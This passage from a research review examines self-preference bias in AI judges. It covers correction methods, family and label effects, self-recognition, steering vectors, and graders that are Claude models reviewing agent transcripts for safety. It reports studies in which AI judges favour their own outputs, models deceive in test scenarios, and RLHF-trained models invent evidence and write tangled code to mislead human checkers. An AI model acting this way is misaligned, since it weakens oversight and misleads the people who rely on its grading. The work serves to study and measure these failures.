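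Chen, Wei and colleagues use the term "harmful self-preference" for cases where a judge chooses its own wrong answer over a right one, and they found more of it in stronger models. This is harmful if the judge's job is to catch errors, but it may not be favoritism. A model that misunderstood a problem when solving it will probably misunderstand it again when judging, so it might have chosen the same wrong answer even if another model had written it.

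### Gold judgments

Most of what people ask chatbots to write has no checkable answer. For such tasks, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compare a judge's verdicts with those of a panel of three other models, whose majority vote they call the gold judgment. They assume that the judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where δ is the real difference in quality, b is the judge's bias, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would pick that answer with probability σ(δ). The DBG score, named for the difference between the biased and the gold judge, is

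DBG = average of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)].

A judge's self-preference is the share of comparisons in which it picks its own answer, minus the share in which the panel picks the judge's answer.

Subtracting the panel's result can reverse a conclusion. In comparisons between Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen awarded itself 52.3% of the wins and Llama awarded Qwen 50.0%, so without the panel Qwen would seem to favor itself slightly. But the panel awarded Qwen 54.5%, which gives a DBG score of −2.2 points and means that Qwen slightly underrated its own answers.

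The panel's judgments match people's reasonably well on average but less well on single answers. When people judged 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models, they preferred the larger model's answer 63% of the time, and the panel preferred it 66% of the time. But the people and the panel agreed on only 74% of the individual pairs.

The size of the score also depends on how evenly matched the answers are. A bias of b = 0.5 raises the chance that a judge picks its own answer by 12 percentage points when the two answers are equally good, but by less than 2 points when an unbiased judge would pick that answer 95% of the time. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, had a DBG score of only 0.6 points, against 2.6 for a Qwen2.5 model of the same size, but the panel already preferred QwQ's answers 92.4% of the time. Converting these averages back to b gives 0.09 for QwQ and 0.11 for the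 Qwen2.5 model, so their biases were about the same. Each figure is based on 500 questions, so biases this small could be due to chance.

More seriously, a judge can get a high DBG score by guessing. Suppose the panel prefers a small model's answers only 5% of the time. If the small model chooses at random, it will pick its own answers 50% of the time, giving it a DBG score of 45 points without any favoritism. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 41.7 points in comparisons with Llama 3.1 70B, about what guessing might produce. The model with 14 billion parameters scored 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models are less biased, but the larger models may just have been better judges.

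### Comparing equally wrong answers

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found a way to separate favoritism from poor judgment. They start with a question where the judge J gave a wrong or inferior answer, o_J, and a reference model gave a better one, o_R. They then find another model, K, whose answer, o_K, was also worse than o_R. The judge compares o_J with o_R, and o_K with o_R.

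Write P(A beats B) for the probability that the judge votes for answer A over answer B. The evaluator-quality correction is the difference

P(o_J beats o_R) − P(o_K beats o_R),

averaged over the questions that the judge got wrong. If several other models also lost to the reference, the second term is the average of the judge's votes for their answers. A judge that is merely confused by a hard question should vote for both losing answers about equally often, which makes the difference zero. A judge that favors itself should vote more often for its own.

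Results on QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading comprehension test, show how much the correction can change the result. The middle column below is the first figure minus the corrected one.

| Judge | Votes for its own wrong answer | Votes for other models' wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 35.3% | 28.8% | +6.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 points |

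Before the correction, the three judges look about equally biased. After it, Llama 4 Scout favors its own wrong answers by only 6.5 points, because it would have given similar answers from other models 28.8% of the votes anyway. The other two judges are more likely to vote for other models' wrong answers than for their own.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the correction to four earlier studies, including the one by Panickssery and colleagues and the two led by researchers named Chen. They found that the judge's uncertainty on hard questions explained, on average, 89.6% of the measured bias. After the correction, about half the results were no longer statistically significant.

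The average reduction is a little misleading, because a result that falls below zero after the correction counts as a reduction of more than 100%. Among the 28 results that stay significant, the correction removes about 75% on average. So when a judge does favor itself, roughly a quarter of the original figure is real.

The results for news summaries changed most. GPT-4 had given its own losing summaries 49.2% of the votes on one set of articles and 47.2% on another. After the correction, these figures became −17.8 and −22.8 points, and GPT-3.5's results were similar. This undermines the early evidence, but it doesn't show that the GPT models are biased against their own writing. For summaries, another model decided which summaries were inferior, and two summaries can both lose to a third while differing a lot in quality. If the other models' losing summaries were better than GPT-4's, an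 unbiased judge would also have given them more votes.

### Where the preference survives

The clearest remaining bias is on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge. Seven of the 11 judges favored their own wrong answers there by a statistically significant margin, and among the Qwen2.5 models the margin grew with model size.

| Judge | Votes for its own wrong answer | After the correction | Questions |
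|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.9% | +2.8 points | 173 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.8% | +10.3 points | 111 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 60.0% | +12.9 points | 70 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 67.6% | +17.1 points | 66 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0% | +19.3 points | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | +23.3 points | 58 |

The same judge can favor itself on one task and not on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest bias on MMLU, but its corrected bias on math problems was −3.8 points. Qwen2.5-72B was more consistent, with a bias of 20.0 points on math and 10.3 on coding. However, its math result comes from only 20 questions because it got so few wrong.

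On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests to chatbots, larger Qwen2.5 models were again more biased. The model with 0.5 billion parameters gave its own losing answers 49.8% of the votes, but the correction reduced this to −0.2 points, which confirms that it was guessing. The corrected figure was 4.9 points for the 7B model, 9.2 for the 14B and 11.9 for the 32B. DBG scores on the same requests showed the opposite trend.

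A formula from Roytburg and colleagues shows how both trends can be correct. If a judge's answers deserve to win a share a of the comparisons, then

overall bias = (1 − a) × votes for its own losing answers − a × votes against its own winning answers.

The DBG score measures this overall bias, in which the two kinds of error can cancel. Suppose a strong model deserves to win half its comparisons. As a judge, it casts 22% of its votes for its own answer when that answer should lose, and 20% against its own answer when that answer should win. Its overall bias is 0.5 × 0.22 − 0.5 × 0.20, or one percentage point. That is close to zero, but the model may still give its own losing answers more credit than it would give another model's.

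The bias in larger models might still come from imperfect matching. A strong model may argue for its wrong answers better than a weaker model does, so even an impartial judge could find them more convincing. Roytburg and colleagues tried two stricter comparisons, one using only answers that made the same mistake and the other using only models of similar overall ability. The results were consistent with the main ones but less precise. This makes differences in ability a less likely explanation, though two models can still argue for the same wrong choice with very different quality. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that the MMLU result may reflect styles of persuasion that models learned in training.

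In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) also found that more capable judges aren't reliably fairer. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers from 20 models to 100 questions, and treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. They measured how often a judge chose its own answer from such a pair, then subtracted a baseline calculated from pairs that didn't include its answers. Across the 20 models, greater ability was often unrelated to bias and was sometimes associated with more of it.

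The main weakness of this method is the scoring. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the difference that Yang and colleagues treated as negligible. Averaging the two scores helps, but many of the pairs treated as equal may still have differed in quality. When three human experts grouped answers by quality, their groupings matched the automatic ones for about 80% of pairs, on a sample chosen to be difficult.

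Not every judge favors its own answers. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the rating each judge gave its own answers with the average rating from the other judges. On one set of difficult questions, the gaps ranged from 90% above the other judges' average, for the small model GLM-4-Flash, to 38% below it, for GPT-4o. The other judges' average can be wrong, and GLM-4-Flash may just have been a poor judge. But if models generally favored their own answers, we wouldn't expect GPT-4o's result.

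Researchers also disagree about whether reasoning helps. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they wrote out a long chain of reasoning before voting. Roytburg and colleagues, who applied the evaluator-quality correction, found no consistent benefit, and Qwen models often became more biased. Reasoning may help a judge find the right answer without making it more impartial when it gets the answer wrong. Yang and colleagues had more success by asking judges to compare answers on several separate qualities instead of giving one overall verdict, which cut their measure of bias by 31.5% on average.

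### Judges and their relatives

Replacing a judge with a different model from the same developer may not remove the favoritism. Models in one family often share training data and parts of their design, so they may also favor similar answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier evidence that judges favor models from their own family, and even unrelated models that work in a similar way. Its experiment leaves out self-judgment, so any favoritism it finds must be toward related models.

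Judges that look at images show a similar pattern. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write captions for 4,500 images and score one another's captions, which gave about 1.3 million scores. They averaged the scores for each pair of writer and judge. They then rescaled the averages by judge, to remove differences in how strict the judges were, and then by writer, to remove differences in how good the writers were. The results measure how much more or less a judge likes a writer's captions than the other judges do.

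All 12 models rated their own captions higher than the other judges did, whether or not they could see human-written captions for comparison. The self-preference score measures this gap relative to how much the judges disagree, and with 12 judges it can't exceed about 3.3. InternVL2.5-8B had the highest score, 3.02, so by this measure its ratings of its own captions were far from the other judges' ratings. If the other 11 judges nearly agreed, though, the difference in points could be small.

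This method can also mistake poor judgment for favoritism. Suppose models that write better captions are also better judges. The good writers recognize that their captions are excellent, while some of the other judges don't. The bad writers fail to see how bad their own captions are. Both groups then rate their own captions higher than the other judges do, although no model treats its own captions specially. Nobody has yet applied a correction like the one from Roytburg and colleagues to these results.

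Koyama and colleagues also found that models in some families favored each other's captions. LLaVA-1.5, for example, favored captions by other LLaVA models. The researchers suggest that this may come from reused components and overlapping training data. Combining several judges' scores reduced the bias, as one would expect if different judges favor different models.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) found no clear evidence that judges favored models from their own family when deciding whether an agent had cheated. The agents built predictive models, and each task included a shortcut that raised the public score but failed on hidden data. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged whether each run had exploited such a shortcut. The agents included two Claude models and GPT-5.4, so each judge could have favored its own family.

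Two judges can differ in strictness without either being biased, so Prasad and colleagues used agents from neither family as a baseline. Suppose the Claude judge accuses these agents of cheating 3 percentage points less often than the GPT judge does. If it also accuses Claude agents 3 points less often, it is more lenient in general and shows no extra leniency toward Claude. A larger gap for Claude agents would suggest family bias.

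The estimated effects were −0.82 percentage points for the Claude judge and +2.51 for the GPT judge, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. As another check, a judge from a third family, GLM-5.2, labeled 59.5% of the runs as cheating, close to the original judges' average of 57.1%. The judges could see each run's final code and its score on the hidden data, so their labels depended much less on taste than a comparison of two essays or captions would. The result is therefore encouraging for audits with clear evidence, but we can infer little from it about judges that grade style or helpfulness.

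### Changing only the author's name

Anthropic tests its models for favoritism because it uses Claude models to review transcripts of other Claude models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, released with the model in April, describes a swap test. A model reads a transcript of an AI agent at work and scores how safely the agent behaved, on a ten-point scale. In some transcripts, the agent does something unacceptable, such as misleading the user or giving itself extra permissions. The prompt attributes the transcript to either Claude or another company's model. The measure of bias is the average score under the Claude label minus the average under the other label.

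In reality, a small model that was not among the graders produced all the transcripts, so the graders never saw their own work. Anthropic also varied whether the system prompt told the grader that it was Claude and whether the grader could reason before scoring.

| Grader | Favoritism toward the Claude label |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Measurable, especially when told that it was Claude |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Less than 0.2 points |
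| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Noticeable in three of the four conditions |
| An earlier version of Claude Mythos Preview | Less than 0.1 points, not significant |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Small but significant, at most 0.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None measurable in any of the four conditions |

The figures for Opus 4.7 and 4.8 come from Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026). They don't show steady improvement, since Mythos Preview showed no significant bias but the later Opus 4.7 was measurably biased. All the recent effects are small, though, and an error of 0.4 points on a ten-point scale would rarely lead a judge to rate a clear violation as acceptable.

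A difference between the labels could also come from reputation. A grader might have learned that Claude is a careful model and score it more generously, as a human grader might. Haiku 4.5's result is harder to explain this way, because Claude's reputation doesn't depend on whether the prompt tells the grader that it is Claude. The comparison also doesn't show whether the Claude label raised the score or the other label lowered it. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that both kinds of label can bias a judge, so a version of the test with no label would help separate the two effects.

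As with any swap test, a result of zero doesn't rule out that the grader prefers its own phrasing. Opus 4.8 could pass this test and still favor its own answers in the comparison that Roytburg and colleagues use, where the authors are anonymous and the texts differ. A developer who wants to rely on a model judge should therefore run both tests.

### The cause of the remaining bias

When a judge gives its own wrong answer more votes than another model's equally wrong one, it might be because the wording is familiar, because the judge recognizes its own writing, or because it finds that kind of argument persuasive. The votes alone can't distinguish these explanations. To test the role of familiar wording, *Who Judges Matters* records how probable each judge finds each answer's wording and checks whether the family bias shrinks after controlling for this.

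These measurements also provide little evidence about whether training selected for the bias, because most cover only finished models. Chen, Wang and colleagues, however, compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. The assistants were generally no more biased than the base models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the DBG score was 25.6 points in the base version and 0.2 in the assistant version.

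If the base model's score reflects real favoritism, the bias was present before any preference training and the later training removed it. But a base model is worse at following judging instructions, and a high DBG score can come from guessing. Applying the evaluator-quality correction to both versions, and to checkpoints between them, would show whether training changed the model's favoritism or only its skill as a judge.

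## What triggers the favor: familiar text, self-recognition and an assigned identity

An AI judge that isn't told who wrote each answer could still favor its own answers because their wording is familiar or because it recognizes them. If the prompt tells the judge who it is or who wrote an answer, it may favor answers that match that identity, even if the identity is false. These explanations lead to different predictions, and more than one can be true.

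| Test | Familiar text | Self-recognition | Assigned identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare own and other texts that are equally predictable | No preference | Prefers the texts it recognizes | No preference without a label |
| Train the judge to recognize its own text | No change | Stronger preference | No change without a label |
| Keep the text and change the label | No change | Little change if it still recognizes the text | Preference follows the label |

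### Familiar text

Perplexity measures how hard a model finds a text to predict. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n),

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model reads "black coffee" and gave "black" a probability of 1/2 and "coffee" a probability of 1/8. The product is 1/16, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had to pick from four equally likely words each time. If it had given both words a probability of 1/2, the perplexity would be 2.

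Models tend to write text to which they assign high probability, so a model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. A judge that scores low-perplexity text higher will therefore favor its own writing, even if it doesn't recognize the writing as its own.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this explanation on Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 conversations in which people compared answers from two models. They first measured how often each of eight judges agreed with people. GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time when people preferred GPT-4's answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. This 52-point gap was the largest of the eight. Some of it may not come from bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 comparisons and the other answer in only 278, so many of the 278 may have been close calls on which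 an impartial judge would also disagree with them.

Wataoka and colleagues then grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity. Four of the six judges they could test favored the more predictable (lower-perplexity) answer more strongly than people did. Among pairs with similar differences in perplexity, those four judges chose an answer about equally often whether or not they had written it, as the familiarity explanation predicts.

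The researchers couldn't test the explanation on GPT-4, the most biased judge, because they couldn't obtain perplexities from it. One of the four judges that fit the explanation, oasst-pythia-12b, slightly underrated its own answers, even though its preference for predictable text should have made it overrate them.

Later evidence suggests that familiarity is only part of the explanation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measures self-preference as a ratio, where 1 means none. Among the quarter of answers most predictable to each judge, the ratio was 1.48 for coding problems but only 1.03 for health questions. That quarter may cover a wide range of predictability, so the judges' own answers may still have been more predictable than the others in it.

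*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examines a different bias, a preference for answers in English over those in Chinese. The judge's preferences had a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 with differences in perplexity. Squared, these figures mean that predictability accounted for roughly 9–16% of the variation in those preferences. The judge still leaned toward English when the difference in perplexity was the same.

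### Recognizing its own writing

The self-preference that Panickssery and colleagues measured mostly disappeared after correction. They also tested whether models could pick out their own summary from a pair. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from those of the GPT models. When GPT-4 saw one summary at a time, it almost never identified itself as the author, even when it was.

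The researchers then used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to pick out their own summaries. Training on examples from 500 articles raised both models' accuracy above 90%. The better a trained model recognized its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear. Training on one set of news articles had the same effect when the models were tested on another.

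As a control, Panickssery and colleagues trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one, and still others to answer at random or always answer "1". Self-recognition and self-preference followed the same linear relationship in these copies. The researchers took this as evidence that the link wasn't an artifact of training for recognition, but the result also shows that unrelated training can change recognition and preference together.

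The link between self-recognition and self-preference could come from the answer format. For both questions, the judge saw an article and two summaries and was asked to answer "1" or "2". A model that has learned to give the number of its own summary may keep doing so when asked which summary is better. Training also made the models more confident, and their scores on the two questions clustered near 0.5 or near the extremes.

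Results from the untrained models are another reason for doubt. On one set of articles, GPT-3.5 tended to prefer the summaries it identified as its own, with a rank correlation of 0.41 between preference and identification. The correlation was 0.73 for Llama 2, which was much worse at recognizing its summaries. A model's preferences can therefore closely match its guesses about authorship even when it recognizes little of its own writing. Panickssery and colleagues describe their results as initial evidence that recognition causes preference, and acknowledge that they haven't proved it.

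### What a model recognizes

Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, compared the base version of Llama 3 8B, which was only pretrained, with the chat version. They showed each model one text at a time and asked whether it had written it. The table shows how often each model gave a higher probability of "yes" to its own text than to a person's. Guessing would give 50%.

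| Type of text | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights of news articles | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| One-sentence news summaries | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Answers based on Wikipedia articles | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continuations of assorted documents | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The chat model did better than chance on every type of text except the Wikipedia answers, while the base model never did. Familiarity doesn't explain the chat model's success, because its claims of authorship had little or no correlation with perplexity, even though its own texts were usually more predictable to it than the human ones.

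However, the chat model may have recognized the general style of AI assistants rather than its own. In a separate test with pairs of texts, Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed every text to the same length. The model could still tell its writing from a person's, but it largely lost the ability to tell it from other chat models' writing. A judge that favored this general style would also favor other assistants, so the bias would mainly hurt human writers.

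The researchers also looked for the internal state behind these judgments. At each layer, a network represents every token as a long list of numbers, called its activations. They averaged the activations for texts that the model correctly identified as its own, and subtracted the average for texts that it correctly attributed to someone else. The result is a steering vector, v. To steer the model, researchers replace its activations h with

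h + αv,

where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes the other way. Adding the vector in the middle layers could make the model claim nearly any text, and subtracting it could make the model deny nearly any text. Removing the vector's direction from the activations cut the share of texts that the model claimed from about half to under 30%, so the model does use this information.

Ackerman and Panickssery also added the vector only to the tokens of the text that the model was reading, not to its answer. This also made the model more likely to claim the text as its own. The vector therefore acts somewhat like a mark of ownership. A self-favoring representation would also have to make a judge rate the marked text more highly, which the researchers didn't test.

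The base model's own texts also activated the direction more than human texts did, but this had no effect on whether it claimed to have written them. This suggests that the base model already represented some of the relevant differences in style, and that the chat model learned in post-training to treat them as signs of its own authorship. The texts that activated the direction most were cheerful and conversational, much like the answers that developers train assistants to give. Since Llama's post-training combined SFT with preference training, comparing the base and chat models doesn't show whether reward played any part.

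### Telling a model who it is

Lehr and colleagues tested whether models favor their own names, which doesn't depend on how well the models write. They gave a model a list of eight positive words, such as "love" and "wonderful", and eight negative words, such as "hate" and "failure". For each word, the model chose between two names, such as GPT and Gemini. The researchers counted a choice as self-favoring if the model paired its own name with a positive word or its rival's name with a negative one. Random choices would be self-favoring 50% of the time on average.

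When tested through their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 favored themselves on 87–98% of the words on average. But when Lehr and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-4o through its API, the interface developers use to build software, it favored itself over Claude on only 51.3% of the words and over Gemini on 52.7%. Neither figure differed significantly from chance.

The difference seems to come from the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. On the ChatGPT website, the system prompt begins by identifying the model as ChatGPT, but the API doesn't add this line. When the researchers used the API to ask GPT-4o which version of Claude it was, it usually replied that it was based on Claude 2.

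This confusion let Lehr and colleagues assign identities by adding a single line to the system prompt, such as "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI". They gave some models a rival's name instead. They also invented a model called Kingo, which no model could have read about in training. The table shows how often the choices favored the model's real name.

| Model and rival name | Told its real name | Told it is the rival |
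|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o against Gemini | 94.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o against Claude | 91.2% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o against Kingo | 92.3% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash against GPT | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash against Claude | 89.5% | 11.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash against Kingo | 91.5% | 5.5% |

The preference followed the assigned name almost completely, except that Gemini became roughly neutral when the researchers told it that it was ChatGPT. The Kingo result is especially informative because a model can't favor Kingo for its reputation.

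The preference extended to the companies behind the models. GPT-4o favored OpenAI over Google on 97.9% of the words under its real name, but on only 10.0% when told it was Gemini. The assigned identity had less effect on its preference between the companies' chief executives. GPT-4o favored Google's Sundar Pichai over OpenAI's Sam Altman under both names, but less strongly under its own.

### Small shifts in real decisions

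Percentages near 100 may make the preference look stronger than it is. The model must choose a name for every word, so even a slight preference can lead it to sort all 16 words the same way. The percentages measure how consistent the preference is, which may differ from how much it would affect a decision.

Lehr and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rate three options that were more realistic, on seven-point scales: a job candidate who praised one model and criticized another, security software built on one of the models, and a medical chatbot built on one of them. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave the candidate who praised GPT 5.17 points and the one who praised Gemini 4.98. When told it was Gemini, it gave them 5.05 and 5.12. The false name reversed the preference but moved the gap between the candidates by only about a quarter of a point.

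Across 12 versions of these tests, changing the name moved the gap by 0.06 to 0.70 points, always in favor of the assigned identity. The shift was statistically significant in 11 versions and was largest when GPT-4o rated the medical chatbot's safety.

Such shifts could decide between two nearly equal options, but they would rarely lead a model to choose a bad one. A model's other beliefs could also outweigh its assigned identity. Gemini rated a medical chatbot built on Claude as safer than one built on Gemini, even when the researchers told it that it was Gemini.

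### The name or the self?

A line such as "You are Kingo" gives the model an identity, but it also puts the name Kingo into the prompt, which might make the model treat the name more favorably. The model may also take the line as an instruction to represent Kingo's maker, as a salesperson would. A system prompt that mentioned Kingo without assigning the name to the model would help test whether the mention alone was enough to produce the favor.

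*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* uses no names. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each chose 20 sentences from the same list of 200 as ingredients for a story. They did this 30 times, then scored one another's selections on a seven-point scale. Because every sentence came from the shared list, writing style could not reveal which model had made a selection.

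Without labels, three judges scored their own selections significantly higher than other models' selections, and two scored their own significantly lower. The researchers then adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that had given one of two neighboring scores at least 81% of the time on every criterion. The average self-preference was then close to zero. They regard this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since each model had characteristic preferences among the sentences. But the judges all read the same sentences, so the selections may not have differed much in how predictable they were.

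The researchers then labeled each selection as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The same selection scored 0.43 points higher on average when it was labeled as the judge's own, regardless of its actual source. Because the selections were identical, familiarity can't explain the difference. Compared with their scores for unlabeled selections, six judges gave higher scores when the label said the selection was their own and lower scores when it said the selection was another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease.

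When the models rated research proposals on a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. Models may associate their own work with particular strengths and weaknesses, rather than rating every aspect of it more highly.

A model's preference for its own name may be separate from its preference for its own text. In the original experiments by Panickssery and colleagues, the prompts described the judge only as a helpful assistant that summarizes news, so its preference for its own unlabeled summaries can't have come from an assigned name. When the researchers added labels, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labeled as their own on one set of articles. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on the other set or for Llama 2.

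### Steering a judge away from itself

If a single direction in a model's activations caused favoritism, removing or reversing it should make the model impartial. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to find such a direction in Llama 3.1 8B. Llama compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's, and a panel of three other models decided which was better. The researchers counted Llama's choice as biased if it chose its own summary and the panel chose the other.

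One steering vector is Llama's average activation on unbiased votes minus its average on biased ones. Another was optimized step by step until it made Llama vote for GPT-3.5's summary in cases where Llama had been biased. The table compares both with DPO training on the panel's choices in tests that hid who had written each summary.

| Method | Biased votes reversed | Justified votes for itself reversed | Justified votes for GPT-3.5 reversed |
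|---|---|---|---|
| DPO training | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Averaged vector | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimized vector | 97% | 47% | 50% |

An ideal method would reverse all the biased votes and none of the justified ones. The averaged vector reversed most of Llama's votes for itself whether or not they were justified, so it mainly pushed the judge toward the other model's summary. The optimized vector reversed about half of the justified votes. DPO corrected fewer biased votes but also reversed far fewer justified ones.

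The panel's choices are another weakness. The researchers compared 283 of them with human judgments, which matched 80.2% of the time overall but only 43.8% of the time in the cases the researchers had labeled as biased. Llama may have been right in many of those cases, which would make them a poor basis for a vector meant to represent bias.

Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that self-preference may involve several directions, or a pattern no single direction can capture. Alternatively, Llama may have no distinct state for favoring itself, and its biased votes may have come from ordinary mistakes about quality.

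### Making "you" and "Bob" look alike

Self-other overlap training makes a model's activations for statements about itself more similar to its activations for statements about others. Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, took inspiration from findings that unusually altruistic people show more overlap in how their brains respond to their own distress and to other people's.

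They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whom they were about. In one pair, either "you" or "Bob" wants to steal an object, and the model has to suggest a room to that person. Training adjusts the network to reduce

loss = average of (activation for "you" − activation for "Bob")²,

where the average is over the activations at one chosen layer.

The test prompt was a similar story in which the model wants to steal a valuable object and keep others from getting it. Bob, a burglar, asks which room the object is in. The researchers counted an answer as deceptive if the model sent Bob to the room with a cheap object instead.

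| Model | Deceptive answers before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 2.7% |

Asking the models to be honest had almost no effect. On a general conversation test, the two larger models lost less than half a point out of ten after the training, and Mistral's score barely changed. All three could still tell Bob's beliefs from their own at least 95% of the time. In a different story about a treasure hunt, deception fell to zero in the two larger models but stayed above 99% in Mistral.

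The training examples closely resemble the test, so the models may have learned a particular answer instead of a general concern for others. A model that wants an object would direct itself to the right room, and the training teaches it to treat Bob's request the same way. The larger models' success in the treasure hunt suggests that they learned something broader, though that story also involved misleading Bob about where something was. The benefit doesn't depend on training the activations directly. In an earlier version of the experiment, Carauleanu and colleagues matched the model's output probabilities instead, and Mistral's deceptive answers fell from 95.2% to 15.9%.

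Deception in this test is also a poor measure of self-favoring, because the prompt gives the model its selfish goal. Carauleanu and colleagues didn't test whether the training makes a model a fairer judge of its own work. Researchers could test this with pairs such as "your answer" and "another model's answer", then repeat the label swaps.

### A link between "me" and "good"

The identity experiments show that telling a model what belongs to it can change its judgment. Some internal representation must carry that information from the prompt to the rating, and it might be self-favoring in the sense used here. But one sentence was enough to make GPT-4o favor Kingo over GPT, so it isn't a lasting attachment to a particular model.

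The favor is better described as an association between "me" and "good", where "me" can be almost any name. A model attached to its own weights would keep favoring them under a different name, but a model with only this association would favor a rival once a prompt assigned it the rival's identity. Replacement decisions with the roles swapped test for a similar reversal.

The evidence that an internal state triggers the favor is still incomplete. Ackerman and Panickssery changed which texts a model identified as its own, but didn't measure whether it then rated them higher. Barzdukas and colleagues used vectors to change which texts a model preferred, but didn't show that those vectors represented ownership. The missing experiment would apply the self-recognition vector to text the judge didn't write and check whether the judge's rating rises.

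None of these studies shows that reward created the link. It could come from pretraining, because people usually describe themselves kindly and companies praise their own products. It could also come from SFT on examples where a named assistant is helpful and competent. The Kingo test would be easy to repeat on checkpoints from each training stage, as long as the base model gets enough examples to follow the task.

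Only one of the experiments varied the reward. Carauleanu and colleagues trained small networks to play a game in which a leader knows which of two landmarks is the goal and a follower goes after it. They rewarded some leaders for luring the follower to the wrong landmark. They compared each leader's activations when the follower was out of sight ("self") with its activations when the follower was nearby ("other"). The deceptive leaders showed less overlap between the two, and with 500 or more episodes, the average overlap was enough to identify them every time.

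The difference in reward produced a difference in the networks because a deceptive leader has to change course when the follower is nearby, while an honest one can ignore the follower and head for the goal. The deceptive leaders learned from their reward to respond to another agent, which they could do without valuing anything for being their own.

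## Training against graders that can be misled or that resemble the model

Because graders make mistakes, training a model on their scores could teach it to oversell its work. The risk may be greater when the grader is the model itself or a closely related one, since it may share the model's mistakes and preferences. But a model can learn what a grader scores highly without favoring anything for being its own, and most of the evidence fits that simpler explanation.

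### Learning to convince people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after RLHF on tasks with known answers. In the reading task, Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a coding model of the same size wrote a program. Paid evaluators then checked the work without knowing whether the model had been through RLHF. Experienced readers had three minutes per answer, and students who knew Python had ten minutes per program.

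The rewards shared some weaknesses with a hurried check. On the reading task, they came from a reward model that imitated human judgments. On the programming task, a program was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for the problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly written simple tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
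|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. The checkers made more mistakes on the later programs despite spending slightly longer on them, so they hadn't become careless. After RLHF, the reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and the coding model wrote tangled programs that passed the checkers' own tests. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

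These models are small and old, and nobody asked them to rate their own answers. They learned to argue better for whatever answer they had picked, which doesn't require valuing that answer more.

### Learning to convince a model judge

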